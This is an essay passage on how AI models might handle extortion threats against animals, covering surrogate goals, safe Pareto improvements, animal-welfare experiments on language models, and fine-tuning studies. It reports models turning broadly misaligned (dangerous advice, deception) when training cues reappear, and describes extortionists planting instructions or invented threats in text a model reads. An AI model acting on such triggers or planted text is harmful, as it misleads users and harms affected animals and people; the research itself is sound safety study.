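The models may have been judging by intelligence rather than species. When a human and a chimpanzee needed the same medicine and were described as equally intelligent, none of the seven models favoured either. When the chimpanzee was described as more intelligent, five of the seven favoured it. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models weigh cognitive capacity, though they warn that their wording drew attention to it and that the questionnaires were probably in the models' training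 data. If they are right, training a model to exclude animals as such would teach it a distinction it doesn't currently make.

Those models are now old, and they were answering questions with nothing at stake. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would use fuel to spare an animal. Nine models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, each directed two tractors bringing in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. The instructions said that the crew's score depended partly on moral conduct, without defining it or mentioning animals. Under those instructions, individual models drove over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they met. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

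Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8, as one would expect if both the animals and the fuel carried some weight in its choices. GPT-4o mini drove over nearly all the animals and comes closest to category exclusion.

Yet these weights changed greatly with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers removed the moral criterion, the share of animals that GPT-5.6 Terra drove over rose from 0.4% to 100%, and all six reasoning models in the comparison exceeded 84%. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share from about 4% to 39%. Indifference that depends so much on wording gives poor protection against an extortionist, who writes part of what the model reads and can remind it to be moral. Such a reminder might have less effect than the developer's instructions,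 and nobody has tested one in this setting.

The pattern across species is also unstable. In the 2025 study, three of four models readily continued sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, while the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly objected. All four usually refused when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. In the tractor game, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones. These results don't show a settled ranking of species, though they don't strictly conflict, since wild animals such as opossums aren't pets.

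*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) found large differences even within one kind of animal use. Ten models booked outings for users who never mentioned animal welfare. They chose a harmless option or declined to book between 19% and 64.7% of the time, compared with 65% for random choice. The low scores partly reflect the design, because the harmful outing always fitted the request best. But the models avoided harm in 83% of bookings when the harmful option was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, and in only 1% when it was a marine park in Orlando. Across the 13 scenarios, they avoided harm more often when more of the public discussion of an activity was about its cruelty. The models seem to have learned which outings people criticise, rather than a weight for dolphins' welfare.

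### What exclusion costs

If hens are excluded, they lose protection in every decision, including the great majority that involve no threat. A small calculation shows how much this could matter, using illustrative numbers and assumptions about threats that favour exclusion.

Suppose exclusion deters every threat, while the conditional policy fails to deter one because the extortionist expects his disguise to work. He then carries out the threat in full, doing the animals 100 units of harm. Over the same period, each model makes 1,000 ordinary decisions that affect animals. In 100 of these, a change that leaves the client 1 unit worse off would spare the animals 5 units of harm. The model on the conditional policy recommends these changes and its clients agree, while the model trained on exclusion never raises them.

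| Illustrative losses | Conditional policy | Category exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Animals hurt in the one threat | 100 | 0 |
| Avoidable harm in 1,000 ordinary decisions | 0 | 500 |
| Clients' cost of avoiding that harm | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 500 |

In this example, concern for animals produces a net gain of 400 units over 1,000 ordinary decisions, or 0.4 units per decision. Excluding animals is therefore better only if there are fewer than 250 such decisions for each threat that exclusion alone deters.

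The tractor game suggests that 0.4 may be too high for current models when nobody mentions morality. At 0.04, the break-even point would be 2,500 decisions, and exclusion would be the better choice in this example. A defender of exclusion can fairly say that a developer loses little by removing concern that rarely affects what a model does. Whether that argument holds depends on what developers expect models to become. In the travel test, instructions describing an ethical travel company raised the share of harmless choices by 17 to 77 percentage points, so a customer may still be able to bring out concern that is nearly absent by default.

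Very large threats also favour exclusion. At 0.1 units per animal, a threat against a million animals is worth 100,000 units. If concern is worth 0.4 units per ordinary decision, it would take 250,000 such decisions to outweigh that threat. People who worry about astronomical suffering have threats of this size or larger in mind. But a model worth threatening on that scale would probably also make ordinary decisions on that scale, such as how to house a billion chickens, and a model trained to exclude animals would ignore the chickens in those decisions too. Exclusion also has an advantage only against threats that the conditional policy fails to deter, because an extortionist who expects a firm refusal has as little to gain from threatening one model as the other.

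An extortionist who learns that the model gives hens no weight can threaten the firm's night watchman instead. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a forum post about superintelligent AI, argues that threatening whatever a target cares about most is so obvious that such a system would think of it without reading discussions of the risk. Extortionists would think of it too. To leave them nothing to threaten, a developer would have to exclude every class, including the people the model works for, whereas a policy of ignoring threats covers all victims at once.

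Switching from hens to a watchman may still be riskier for the threatener, because attacking a person carries a longer prison sentence. The more he risks, the more often the AI must give in for his threats to be profitable. Excluding the victims who are least risky to hurt might therefore deter some people who would never hurt a human being. This seems to be the best reply available to defenders of exclusion, but it fails against bluffers and against anyone who could simulate a person as easily as a hen.

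When an extortionist does carry out a threat, the hens suffer just as much whether or not the model's values include them. Because the model's values give that suffering no weight, a developer who used those values to evaluate the model would find no failures. The training might also weaken the model's concern for beings outside the excluded class, which is a separate empirical question.

### Simulated hens and uploaded people

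It is easy to tell a hen from a person, but the most extreme threats are unlikely to involve living hens. Suppose a developer has excluded animals, and an extortionist threatens to run a program that reproduces a hen's brain in detail. If "animal" means a living creature, the simulated hen is not excluded. It may still matter morally, and the extortionist can make a million copies. The developer could exclude everything that exists only as software, but that would also exclude a human upload, a hypothetical working copy of a person's brain that might remember its children and ask about them.

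*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts something as a digital mind if it meets several criteria from a list, which leaves room for borderline cases. It also notes that people can more easily tell which systems seem to matter morally than which ones actually do. A developer could decide which systems to exclude by their appearance, but an extortionist would then control that appearance. He could give a simple program a child's voice, and the model would have to judge whether the child was real instead of judging whether the threat was real.

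The argument from simplicity is therefore strongest for farm animals, but the conditional policy can often work there too, because there is a message, a sender and a shed to investigate. A rule that ignores motives would be most useful against acausal threats, but the argument is weakest there because the supposed victims are often simulated minds that nobody knows how to classify.

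## The case for keeping concern and redirecting threats

A third option is for the developer to give extortionists something harmless to threaten instead, and have the model take that threat as seriously as a threat to animals. The model keeps its concern for animals and doesn't have to refuse more threats. If it does refuse and the extortionist carries out the threat, no animal suffers.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed redirecting threats in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" a year later in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She therefore makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence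 of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the plan works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses, he will at worst make the sphere.

Baumann doubted that people could change their goals like this and thought AI systems were more promising. Oesterheld and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which someone threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves a local market. The owner tells his AI agent to treat a threat to burn $100 exactly like the threat to buy the advertisements. The threatener has the same chance of getting her way and loses the same $100 if she carries out the threat, but burning the money doesn't harm the business.

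The same arrangement could protect the animals in the shed. The developer leaves all the weights wᵢ in the model's sum unchanged and adds one new loss, which applies when a threatener burns his own money because the model refused. The developer sets this loss equal to the harm he could have done to the animals for the same cost. When the firm asks for help with a poultry shed the next day, the model cares about the birds as much as before.

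Redirecting threats helps most when refusing them does the most damage, as with the model described earlier that concedes to 15% of threats. The extortionist carries out 85 of every 100 threats, and the animals lose 100 units each time, or 8,500 in total. If he threatens to burn money instead, he still earns an average of 0.65 per threat and the firm still gives up 15 passwords, but the animals lose nothing.

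Those 15 passwords are the main drawback. Baumann accepts that a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortionists from gaining resources, and suggests combining it with other defences. He also describes a more ambitious version in which the target really comes to oppose something its original values favour. An extortionist might then threaten to give $100 to an animal sanctuary, and the animals would benefit if he carried out the threat. Baumann calls this version brittle, since the target must not oppose donations to sanctuaries when no one is making a threat.

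### Changes that leave no party worse off

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized and formalized the idea in 2022 under the name "safe Pareto improvements". A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, state the condition for players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Let p be the programs the players would have used and U(p) the resulting payoffs. A transformation f of those programs is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every player,

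U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p

and if at least one player does strictly better for some p.

In their example, two people send AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting. Each has a favourite slot, worth 3 to her and 1 to the other person. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing. If both assistants insist on their own principal's favourite, there is no meeting. To avoid this, the two people could tell their assistants to bargain as they otherwise would, but to take the third slot if they fail to agree. Neither person has to give up her favourite in advance or agree on who would have won.

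That last feature makes these improvements unusual. Most bargains require the parties to estimate what would happen without one, and they may disagree. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. If both drivers expect to win, neither will accept a coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead replace the game with one in which every payoff moves halfway towards 5. A crash now gives each driver −2 instead of −9, and a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1. The best responses are the same as before, so the drivers should make the same choices and end up better off whatever those choices are.

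This argument assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. For threats, this implies that an extortionist who can burn money instead of hurting animals, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, will threaten as often and demand as much as before. That is plausible for someone who only wants the password. But someone who enjoys cruelty is playing a different game, because he gets no pleasure from burning money.

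Where the assumption holds, the developer doesn't have to estimate whether a threat would have succeeded. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that paying potential extortionists to stay away would require that estimate. They also note that a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, unlike a commitment never to give in. This matters because threateners may punish a target for becoming harder to threaten, and Baumann expects the punishment to fall on whatever the target originally cared about. He suggests introducing a surrogate goal before any policy of standing firm, so that the surrogate goal deflects this punishment too.

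### What the threatener would lose

The extortionist will switch to burning money only if it suits him at least as well as hurting the animals. Ideally, according to Baumann, the surrogate goal would make threats neither more nor less attractive. That is hard to achieve, because some people can make a threat more easily than others, and this changes over time.

Suppose the developer estimates that tormenting the animals would cost an extortionist $100, counting his time and the risk of arrest, and so matches it with burning $100. The password is worth $1,000 to him and the model gives in to 15% of either kind of threat. His average gain from threatening to burn the money is then $65 (0.15 × $1,000 − 0.85 × $100). Real extortionists might have quite different costs:

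| Real cost of hurting the animals | Average gain from threatening the animals | Average gain from threatening to burn $100 | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $133 | $65 | Threatens the animals |
| $100 | $65 | $65 | Either |
| $500 | −$275 | $65 | Threatens to burn money |

The first man is reckless or has little to lose, and the surrogate goal does not deflect him. The last man would never have threatened animals, perhaps because he fears prison, but now he has an easy and legal way to put pressure on the model. His threats harm no animals, but the firm will lose passwords to him.

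Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information of this kind as one of two key obstacles. His later model, in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), focuses on what only the threatener knows about the downsides he faces, such as damage to his reputation or the reactions of third parties. Reducing the downsides of the surrogate threat would win over more people like the first man, but it would also attract more people like the last.

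Even the man in the middle gains nothing by leaving the animals alone, since both threats earn him $65. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the model somewhat less likely to give in when he threatens what the user really cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a small discount instead in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The model might respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat against the animals that cost $105 to carry out. The discount also compensates the extortionist for the risk that the model doesn't really care about the money.

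The surrogate threat must also be adjustable in size. If the model cared about only a single platinum sphere of fixed size as the surrogate, an extortionist who wanted to increase the pressure would have to threaten the animals too. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate that can grow without limit, such as a sphere that can be made larger. Burning money can also be scaled up without limit.

A harder problem arises when several parties care about the same victims. Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives also want her to live, and that each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. Bob may then go back to threatening Alice's life, because that puts pressure on the whole family at once. Likewise, a threat to torment a thousand animals could influence the firm, the public and any number of AI systems, while a threat to burn $100 influences only agents that have adopted that surrogate goal. Baumann's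 solution would require all these agents to coordinate their choices, and he doesn't know how they would.

### What the threatener has to believe

An extortionist who has never heard of the surrogate goal, or who thinks it is a trick, will threaten the animals. The model still cares about the animals and responds as it would have without the surrogate goal, so Baumann considers this failure no worse than not having one.

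Baumann recommends announcing a surrogate goal before adopting it. Once Alice really hates platinum spheres, she has a reason to keep quiet about them, because telling people invites threats. A developer can announce the goal in advance, and an extortionist can also test a widely available model by sending it both kinds of threat and counting how often it gives in to each. But he can only observe how the model behaves in tests, and the developer would like him to believe in the surrogate goal even if the model actually refuses every such threat.

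The goal might also not last. Yudkowsky, who independently proposed something similar, thought it would fail because the agent would want to change its values again. It might replace the sphere with another surrogate goal, or get rid of the sphere so that nobody could use it. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals, and he doesn't think the objection is fatal. He adds that an agent following updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its values. It would act as if it cared about the sphere because that was the best policy.

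The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda makes a similar point without relying on any decision theory. It requires only "concession equivalence", which means the model is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally severe and credible threat against what it originally cared about. Because this concerns how the model responds to threats, a developer could aim for it without giving the model a new value.

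### Why agents might opt out

A safe Pareto improvement benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but each party still has to want to adopt it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three reasons a party might refuse.

The other side might bargain harder because conflict has become less harmful. The agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A developer who knows that carried-out threats now only burn money has less reason to let the model concede. Suppose the model starts giving in to 5% of surrogate threats instead of 15%, while its response to threats against animals stays the same. With the figures used earlier, the extortionist's average gain from a surrogate threat falls from 0.65 to −0.45, and he goes back to threatening animals.

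The agenda discusses two possible safeguards. "Participation independence" requires the model to bargain as it would have if the extortionist had ignored the surrogate goal. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to bargain as it would have if it had known beforehand that the extortionist would ignore the goal. A negotiator would satisfy the first requirement but violate the second if she demanded 60% of a resource whether or not the other side took part, but only because she expected it to take part and would otherwise have demanded 50%. The agenda leaves open which safeguard a cautious counterpart would insist on.

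A party might also fear that others will refuse the arrangement and exploit those who accept it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players will still prefer programs that can renegotiate after a failed bargain, if they are certain that others won't punish them for it and if they choose such a program whenever doing so leaves them no worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the assumption about punishment needs more scrutiny, because an opponent who can't see the details of a program might bargain harder against anyone known to renegotiate.

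Finally, the parties might each insist on a different improvement and fail to agree on any. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly address this by showing that, under similar assumptions, each player will get at least the lowest payoff she could get from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example that payoff is 1, which the third slot provides, so neither person does worse than if she had given in completely. Their proofs apply to programs that commit independently and can read each other exactly, and current language models can't read an extortionist's mind that way.

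Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. One of the agenda's examples is a rule that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but it would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. The agenda also reports an argument that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other commitments about bargaining. If that is right, a developer who wants both defences shouldn't begin by training the model to refuse every threat. Once the model never concedes, an extortionist gains no more by threatening to burn money than by threatening to hurt animals, and if he carries out a threat from spite, he has no reason to choose burning money.

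### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and reviewed each one twice by hand. In one of them, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that David, who owns a restaurant, buy a listing in its business directory. Each scenario has three versions:

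- In the default version, the threatener will do something harmful, such as spread damaging rumours about the restaurant.
- In the surrogate version, he will burn the amount of his own money that the default threat would have cost him.
- In the pointless version, he will spend the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

The pointless version tests whether a model has learned about burning money in particular or gives in to anything worded as a threat. In early trials, even strong models often conceded to pointless threats as much as to default ones, while some models never conceded to anything. The researchers therefore added long instructions telling the models to give in to severe, credible threats and to ignore silly ones. The concession rates in the experiment partly reflect those instructions, so they are poor evidence of how models respond to threats without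 them.

The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second method was fine-tuning. The third split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation with the model:

1. Decide whether the text contains a threat to burn the threatener's own money.
2. If it does, rewrite the text so that he makes an equally costly default threat.
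3. Respond to the rewritten text, or to the original text if step 1 found no such threat.

The model that responds in step 3 is not shown that the original threat was to burn money. Otherwise it could reason that the threat is harmless and safe to refuse, which would make the surrogate goal useless. The fourth method was the same except that it used a fine-tuned model for the rewriting, trained on 71 scenarios and tested on the other 30.

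#### How the fine-tuning worked

The researchers fine-tuned the model to match two concession rates. The first, pₛ, is how often the original model gives in to the default threat in scenario s. The second, qₛ, is how often the trained model gives in to the surrogate threat in the same scenario. Ideally, training would directly reduce a loss that measures the distance between qₛ and pₛ. However, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only example answers, and the exact rates were impractical to calculate because the models wrote out their reasoning before deciding. The researchers used sampled answers instead. If the original model gave in to a default threat in 2 of 10 samples, the surrogate threat should appear in the training set with about two concessions for every eight refusals.

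They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. The training also included default threats, to keep the model's response to them unchanged, and pointless threats, which it was to refuse. They obtained the answers in three ways:

- **A:** GPT-3.5's own answers to the default threats, attached to the surrogate threats.
- **B:** GPT-4's answers to the default threats, attached in the same way.
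- **C:** GPT-4's answers to the surrogate threats themselves, after a prompt explaining surrogate goals.

For B and C, they discarded surplus answers to bring the rates of concession and refusal close to GPT-3.5's original rates. Under A and B, the model learned to respond to a threat to burn money by reasoning about something else, such as rumours. This worked, though it looks like an odd lesson, and A did better than B across the measures. Training on decisions without reasoning worked poorly.

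The researchers scored each method by estimating the average of (qₛ − pₛ)² across scenarios, usually from 20 answers per scenario. Even if both true rates were 50%, two sets of 20 answers would typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance. The researchers subtracted the expected effect of chance, which is why some of their estimates came out slightly below zero.

#### What they found

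Fine-tuning matched the target rates best, the three-step method was nearly as accurate, and the simple prompt was much less accurate. Fine-tuning was tested only on GPT-3.5, but the three-step method did better than the simple prompt on every language model tested.

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats surrogate threats like default threats | Poorly | Best | Close second |
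| Leaves responses to default threats unchanged | Poorly | Very well | Very well |
| Change in scenarios without threats | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Effect on tests of ability | Worse for some models | Little or none | Little or none |

The third row comes from 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. In 266, someone intends to burn it, for instance as performance art, and in the other 950 it would burn by accident. A model with a well-confined surrogate goal should behave in these scenarios as it did before it had the goal. The percentages are square roots of average squared changes, so very different patterns can produce the same figure. A figure of 9% could mean that the chance of intervening moved by 9 percentage points in every scenario, or that the model completely reversed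 its behaviour in about ten scenarios and didn't change in the rest. The second pattern might be worse for a developer worried about leakage.

It is also unclear how much of the 9% came from the fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models in that comparison also received the simple prompt. That prompt alone produced a change of just over 5% when models wrote out their reasoning. The result shows that training and the prompt together somewhat affected behavior beyond responses to threats.

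The researchers also looked for wider changes by asking models whether they agreed with statements typical of various personas, including psychopathic and power-seeking ones. Agreement barely changed under any method. This is reassuring but limited evidence. Models refused to answer so often that only 197 of roughly 2,200 statements were usable. Of those, 45 were about deferring to experts and only one was about utilitarianism. None of the persona categories was about animals.

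Another test, D, used answers obtained as in B but trained the model only on scenarios where carrying out the default threat would be immoral because it meant, for example, injuring someone or spreading lies. The researchers then tested the model on scenarios where the harm was only economic. They don't draw a separate conclusion from D in their discussion of the results. The reverse test would be more useful here, since a developer might train a model on threats involving money and then need it to handle threats of torture.

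This shows that a few dozen scenarios can teach an old model to treat one narrowly defined threat like another, but not that a model can learn to refuse threats while still caring about the victims. Oesterheld and colleagues say their methods could easily be extended to make a model concede less to default threats, but they didn't test this. Their models also had only two choices, to give in or not, and the stakes were mostly money. A model facing the man with the shed should be able to refuse and call the police. The researchers acknowledge that once a target can take countermeasures, the matching response to a surrogate threat is no longer obvious. For example, calling the police would achieve very little if the surrogate threat came from someone who planned to burn his own money.

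### Handling threats outside the model's weights

The three-step method caused the fewest side effects, probably because it doesn't change the model. The software around the model decides which text the model sees, and it passes on requests that contain no surrogate threat unchanged, so any change in ordinary conversations should come from mistakes in the first step. The model's self-concept is unlikely to change, because nothing in its training or final instructions suggests that it is a different kind of character.

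A developer could use the same approach for the conditional policy, though nobody seems to have tried it. One copy of the model would read the extortionist's whole message and choose the best response short of conceding, such as alerting the police. Another copy would see only the demand, with the threat removed, and judge whether the firm had a good enough reason to comply anyway. Together they would carry out both steps of the policy without further training.

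The arrangement still depends on recognising threats. An extortionist posing as a vet could fool a separate detector as easily as he could fool the model. He also writes the text the detector reads, and may include instructions meant to mislead it. Oesterheld and colleagues told their detector to disregard any instructions in that text, but their scenarios didn't include an extortionist trying to evade it. Burning one's own money is also much easier to define than leverage in general.

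Rewriting text can fail in more ordinary ways. GPT-3.5 refused to translate surrogate threats into default ones so often that the researchers obtained valid three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Removing a threat may lead to fewer refusals than writing one, but in a long negotiation the threat could be spread over many messages and mixed with facts that the second copy needs. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run it without the surrounding software.

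The approach is least suited to acausal threats. If a model convinces itself that a distant agent will punish its refusal, there is no message for a detector to find. The software could monitor the model's written reasoning, but would miss any reasoning the model didn't write down.

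## Whether a model can learn when the rule applies

If software outside the model isn't enough, a developer may need to train the rule into the model itself. The model then has to learn when the rule applies and what should change when it does. If it misjudges when the rule applies, it will ignore the wrong messages. Even if it recognises a threat correctly, it may make the wrong change and stop taking the hens' welfare into account for the rest of the conversation.

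### Two ways to misjudge a message

A model can mistake a real threat for an emergency. Suppose a supplier switches off his chicks' heating because he has heard that a firm's model won't let animals suffer. He then writes to the firm that the heating has failed and that the chicks will freeze by morning unless it releases a deposit early. The model believes him and releases the deposit.

A model can also mistake an honest message for a threat. A frightened, angry night worker at a rescue centre writes that two hundred hens will go hungry unless the firm releases a feed delivery tonight, and that the firm will be to blame. Her message has a demand, a deadline and suffering animals, so it looks more like extortion than the supplier's does, even though she didn't cause the shortage and doesn't gain from it.

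With acausal threats, the rule has to apply to the model's own reasoning. Suppose the firm asks the model to divide a research budget. While comparing projects, the model concludes that some future agent wants one of them funded and would simulate millions of suffering hens if the model declined. Nobody has sent the model a message, so if it had learned to look for a stranger making demands, it would miss this threat.

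A model that instead learned to apply the rule whenever it thinks "someone will hurt animals if I say no" would make the opposite mistake. When advising a firm on a contract to supply eggs, it might correctly reason that a crueller farm will take the contract if the firm turns it down. That farm would be mistreating hens to make money rather than to influence the model, so the model should count the hens' suffering in full.

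### How many threats the model can miss

In the earlier deterrence example, where c = 1 and D = 10, threats pay once the model concedes to more than about 9% of them. Suppose the model never concedes to a threat it recognises, but concedes to 60% of those it fails to recognise. If it misses a share m of all threats, its concession rate is 0.6m, and deterrence requires

0.6m < 1/11, so m < 15% (approximately)

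At a miss rate of 10%, the extortionist loses an average of 0.34 per threat. At 20% he gains 0.32.

A limit of 15% is harder to meet than it sounds, because it applies to the threats that extortionists choose to send, and they will choose the ones that work. A model might catch 95% of the threats in a developer's test but only half of those from people who fake a heating failure. It would concede to the fakers 30% of the time. The limit is also much lower for some extortionists. If an extortionist loses only 0.1 by carrying out a threat, the model must miss fewer than 2% of threats. If the extortionist can try a hundred independent conversations and needs to succeed only once, the model can miss only about one threat in 600.

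False alarms hurt animals directly. In the earlier example, ten thousand of the million conversations involve animals, and ten of those contain a threat to them. If the model misclassifies 1% of the other 9,990 as threats, it will apply the rule to about 100 honest messages and at most ten real threats. Making the model more likely to classify a message as a threat would reduce missed threats but increase false alarms.

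The harm from a false alarm depends on what the model does once it suspects a threat. Under the two-step rule, it still considers the animals when choosing how to refuse. A model that distrusts the night worker might hold back the delivery but phone the rescue centre, or ask a nearby farm to bring feed. The hens go hungry only if nothing else could have helped. If the model instead stops considering the animals whenever it suspects a threat, it will do nothing for the hens in any of those hundred conversations.

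### When a trigger sets off more than it should

The best evidence on what models learn to do only when a trigger is present comes from training on harmful examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied several methods that developers had hoped would prevent emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training. The experiments mainly used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models. The methods seemed to work when the researchers asked ordinary questions, but the bad behaviour returned when they added cues that resembled the training data.

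One experiment trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do on a boring road trip. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

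The model had learned a condition, since it behaved well away from the sea. But the condition had widened from fish recipes to anything maritime, and the behaviour had widened from poisoning food to giving harmful answers in general. Other experiments showed the same pattern, at rates from under 1% to over 30%:

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the training |
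|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure computer code, 80% helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture (GPT-4.1) | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a snippet of Python code. In the last, it was a note about preparing materials for a class. Neither cue is a request for anything harmful. Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that the behaviour the cues trigger is broad, including dangerous advice, extreme opinions and deception on subjects unrelated to the training.

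If training on threats had a similar effect, a threat might make the model callous in general instead of just making it refuse the demand. The model would refuse to send the extortionist the password, but it might also fail to call the police. If the manager then asked in the same conversation about the poultry shed, the model might recommend less space for each bird, because the threat would still be in the text it was responding to. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would miss this, because the model would answer them as compassionately as before.

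People could also exploit such a trigger without wanting a concession. A builder who wants a cheap, cramped hen shed approved could paste an invented threat against hens into the project file, and the model reviewing the plans might then ignore the hens' welfare.

Training on threats might go better than this. A kind person might refuse an extortionist, whereas putting poison in a recipe is plainly malicious. The training dialogues could also show kindness alongside the refusals, while the fish recipes contained nothing good for the model to associate with fish. So developers can't use the rates in these experiments to predict how often threat training would go wrong, but the experiments do show that they have to test the model's compassion while a threat is in the prompt.

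### Why training may teach a broader lesson

Many changes to a model's parameters would produce the desired answers on a small set of examples, and training finds some more easily than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study by Soligo and colleagues earlier that year found that training reaches general misalignment much more easily than the narrow kind, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a change is efficient if it fits the examples well with only a small adjustment to the parameters, and stable if the fit survives further small disturbances.

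A toy calculation shows how this could matter for threats. Suppose that training favours the change with the lowest total of

error on the examples + size of the change

Suppose training selects the change with the lowest sum of size and errors. Caring less about animals everywhere might be a simple change, of size 1. Refusing threats while caring as much as before might have size 3, because the model has to recognise leverage and respond differently only then. If every training dialogue contains a threat and ends with the refusal, both changes fit the examples perfectly, so training selects the general one, which has the smaller size. Now suppose the developer adds dialogues in which hens are in danger and nobody is making a threat. A model that cares less about animals gets these wrong. If its errors add 5, its total rises to 6, and training selects the narrow change, whose total is still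 3. Real training doesn't minimise exactly this sum, and the numbers are invented, but the example shows why the dialogues without threats are so important.

Changing how the training runs may not stop a model from applying a narrow lesson too broadly. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better on other questions, and found no meaningful example. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the financial examples better were also more misaligned elsewhere. They tested only a few learning-rate patterns, so there may still be a way to confine the effect to financial advice.

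Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is predictable. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean distance predicted the order perfectly.

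For a model trained on threats against animals, the closest prompts would presumably be other conversations about animals in danger. Any coldness would therefore affect the vet and the night worker first, and a test of general moral questions might miss it. Before training, developers could use the same measurement to find the honest pleas closest to their threat dialogues and include them in the training.

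The form of the examples matters too. Li and colleagues changed the form of three sets of training data but kept the content the same. They turned two sets into computer code and the third, which was insecure code, into advice. Misalignment fell by about half on average. An extortionist might use an email, a spreadsheet comment or a line in a log file, so a model trained only on chat messages could miss threats in those places.

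### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also try to stop the broader lesson from becoming the model's default. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently introduced a method in which developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training, then remove it before the model is used. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the model was trained with an instruction to always speak Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English without the instruction.

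The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of that work suggests that this happens because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so the training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. In threat training, the unwanted trait would be coldness towards animals. The developer could put an instruction such as "You do not care what happens to animals" before each dialogue, in the hope that it would account for any coldness in the model's answers.

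The learned behaviour may come to depend on the instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that this can happen to wanted traits as well as unwanted ones. A model might learn to refuse extortionists only when the instruction is present, so the training would be useless once the developer removed the instruction. Varying the instruction's wording helped the wanted trait carry over, but more of the unwanted trait carried over too.

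Dubiński and colleagues found that an instruction used in training can become a trigger for misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer such questions incorrectly. When they later gave the model the same instruction word for word and asked it unrelated questions, its answers showed broad misalignment. The rate was 21.6% if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under two similar instructions, one harmless and one with the opposite meaning.

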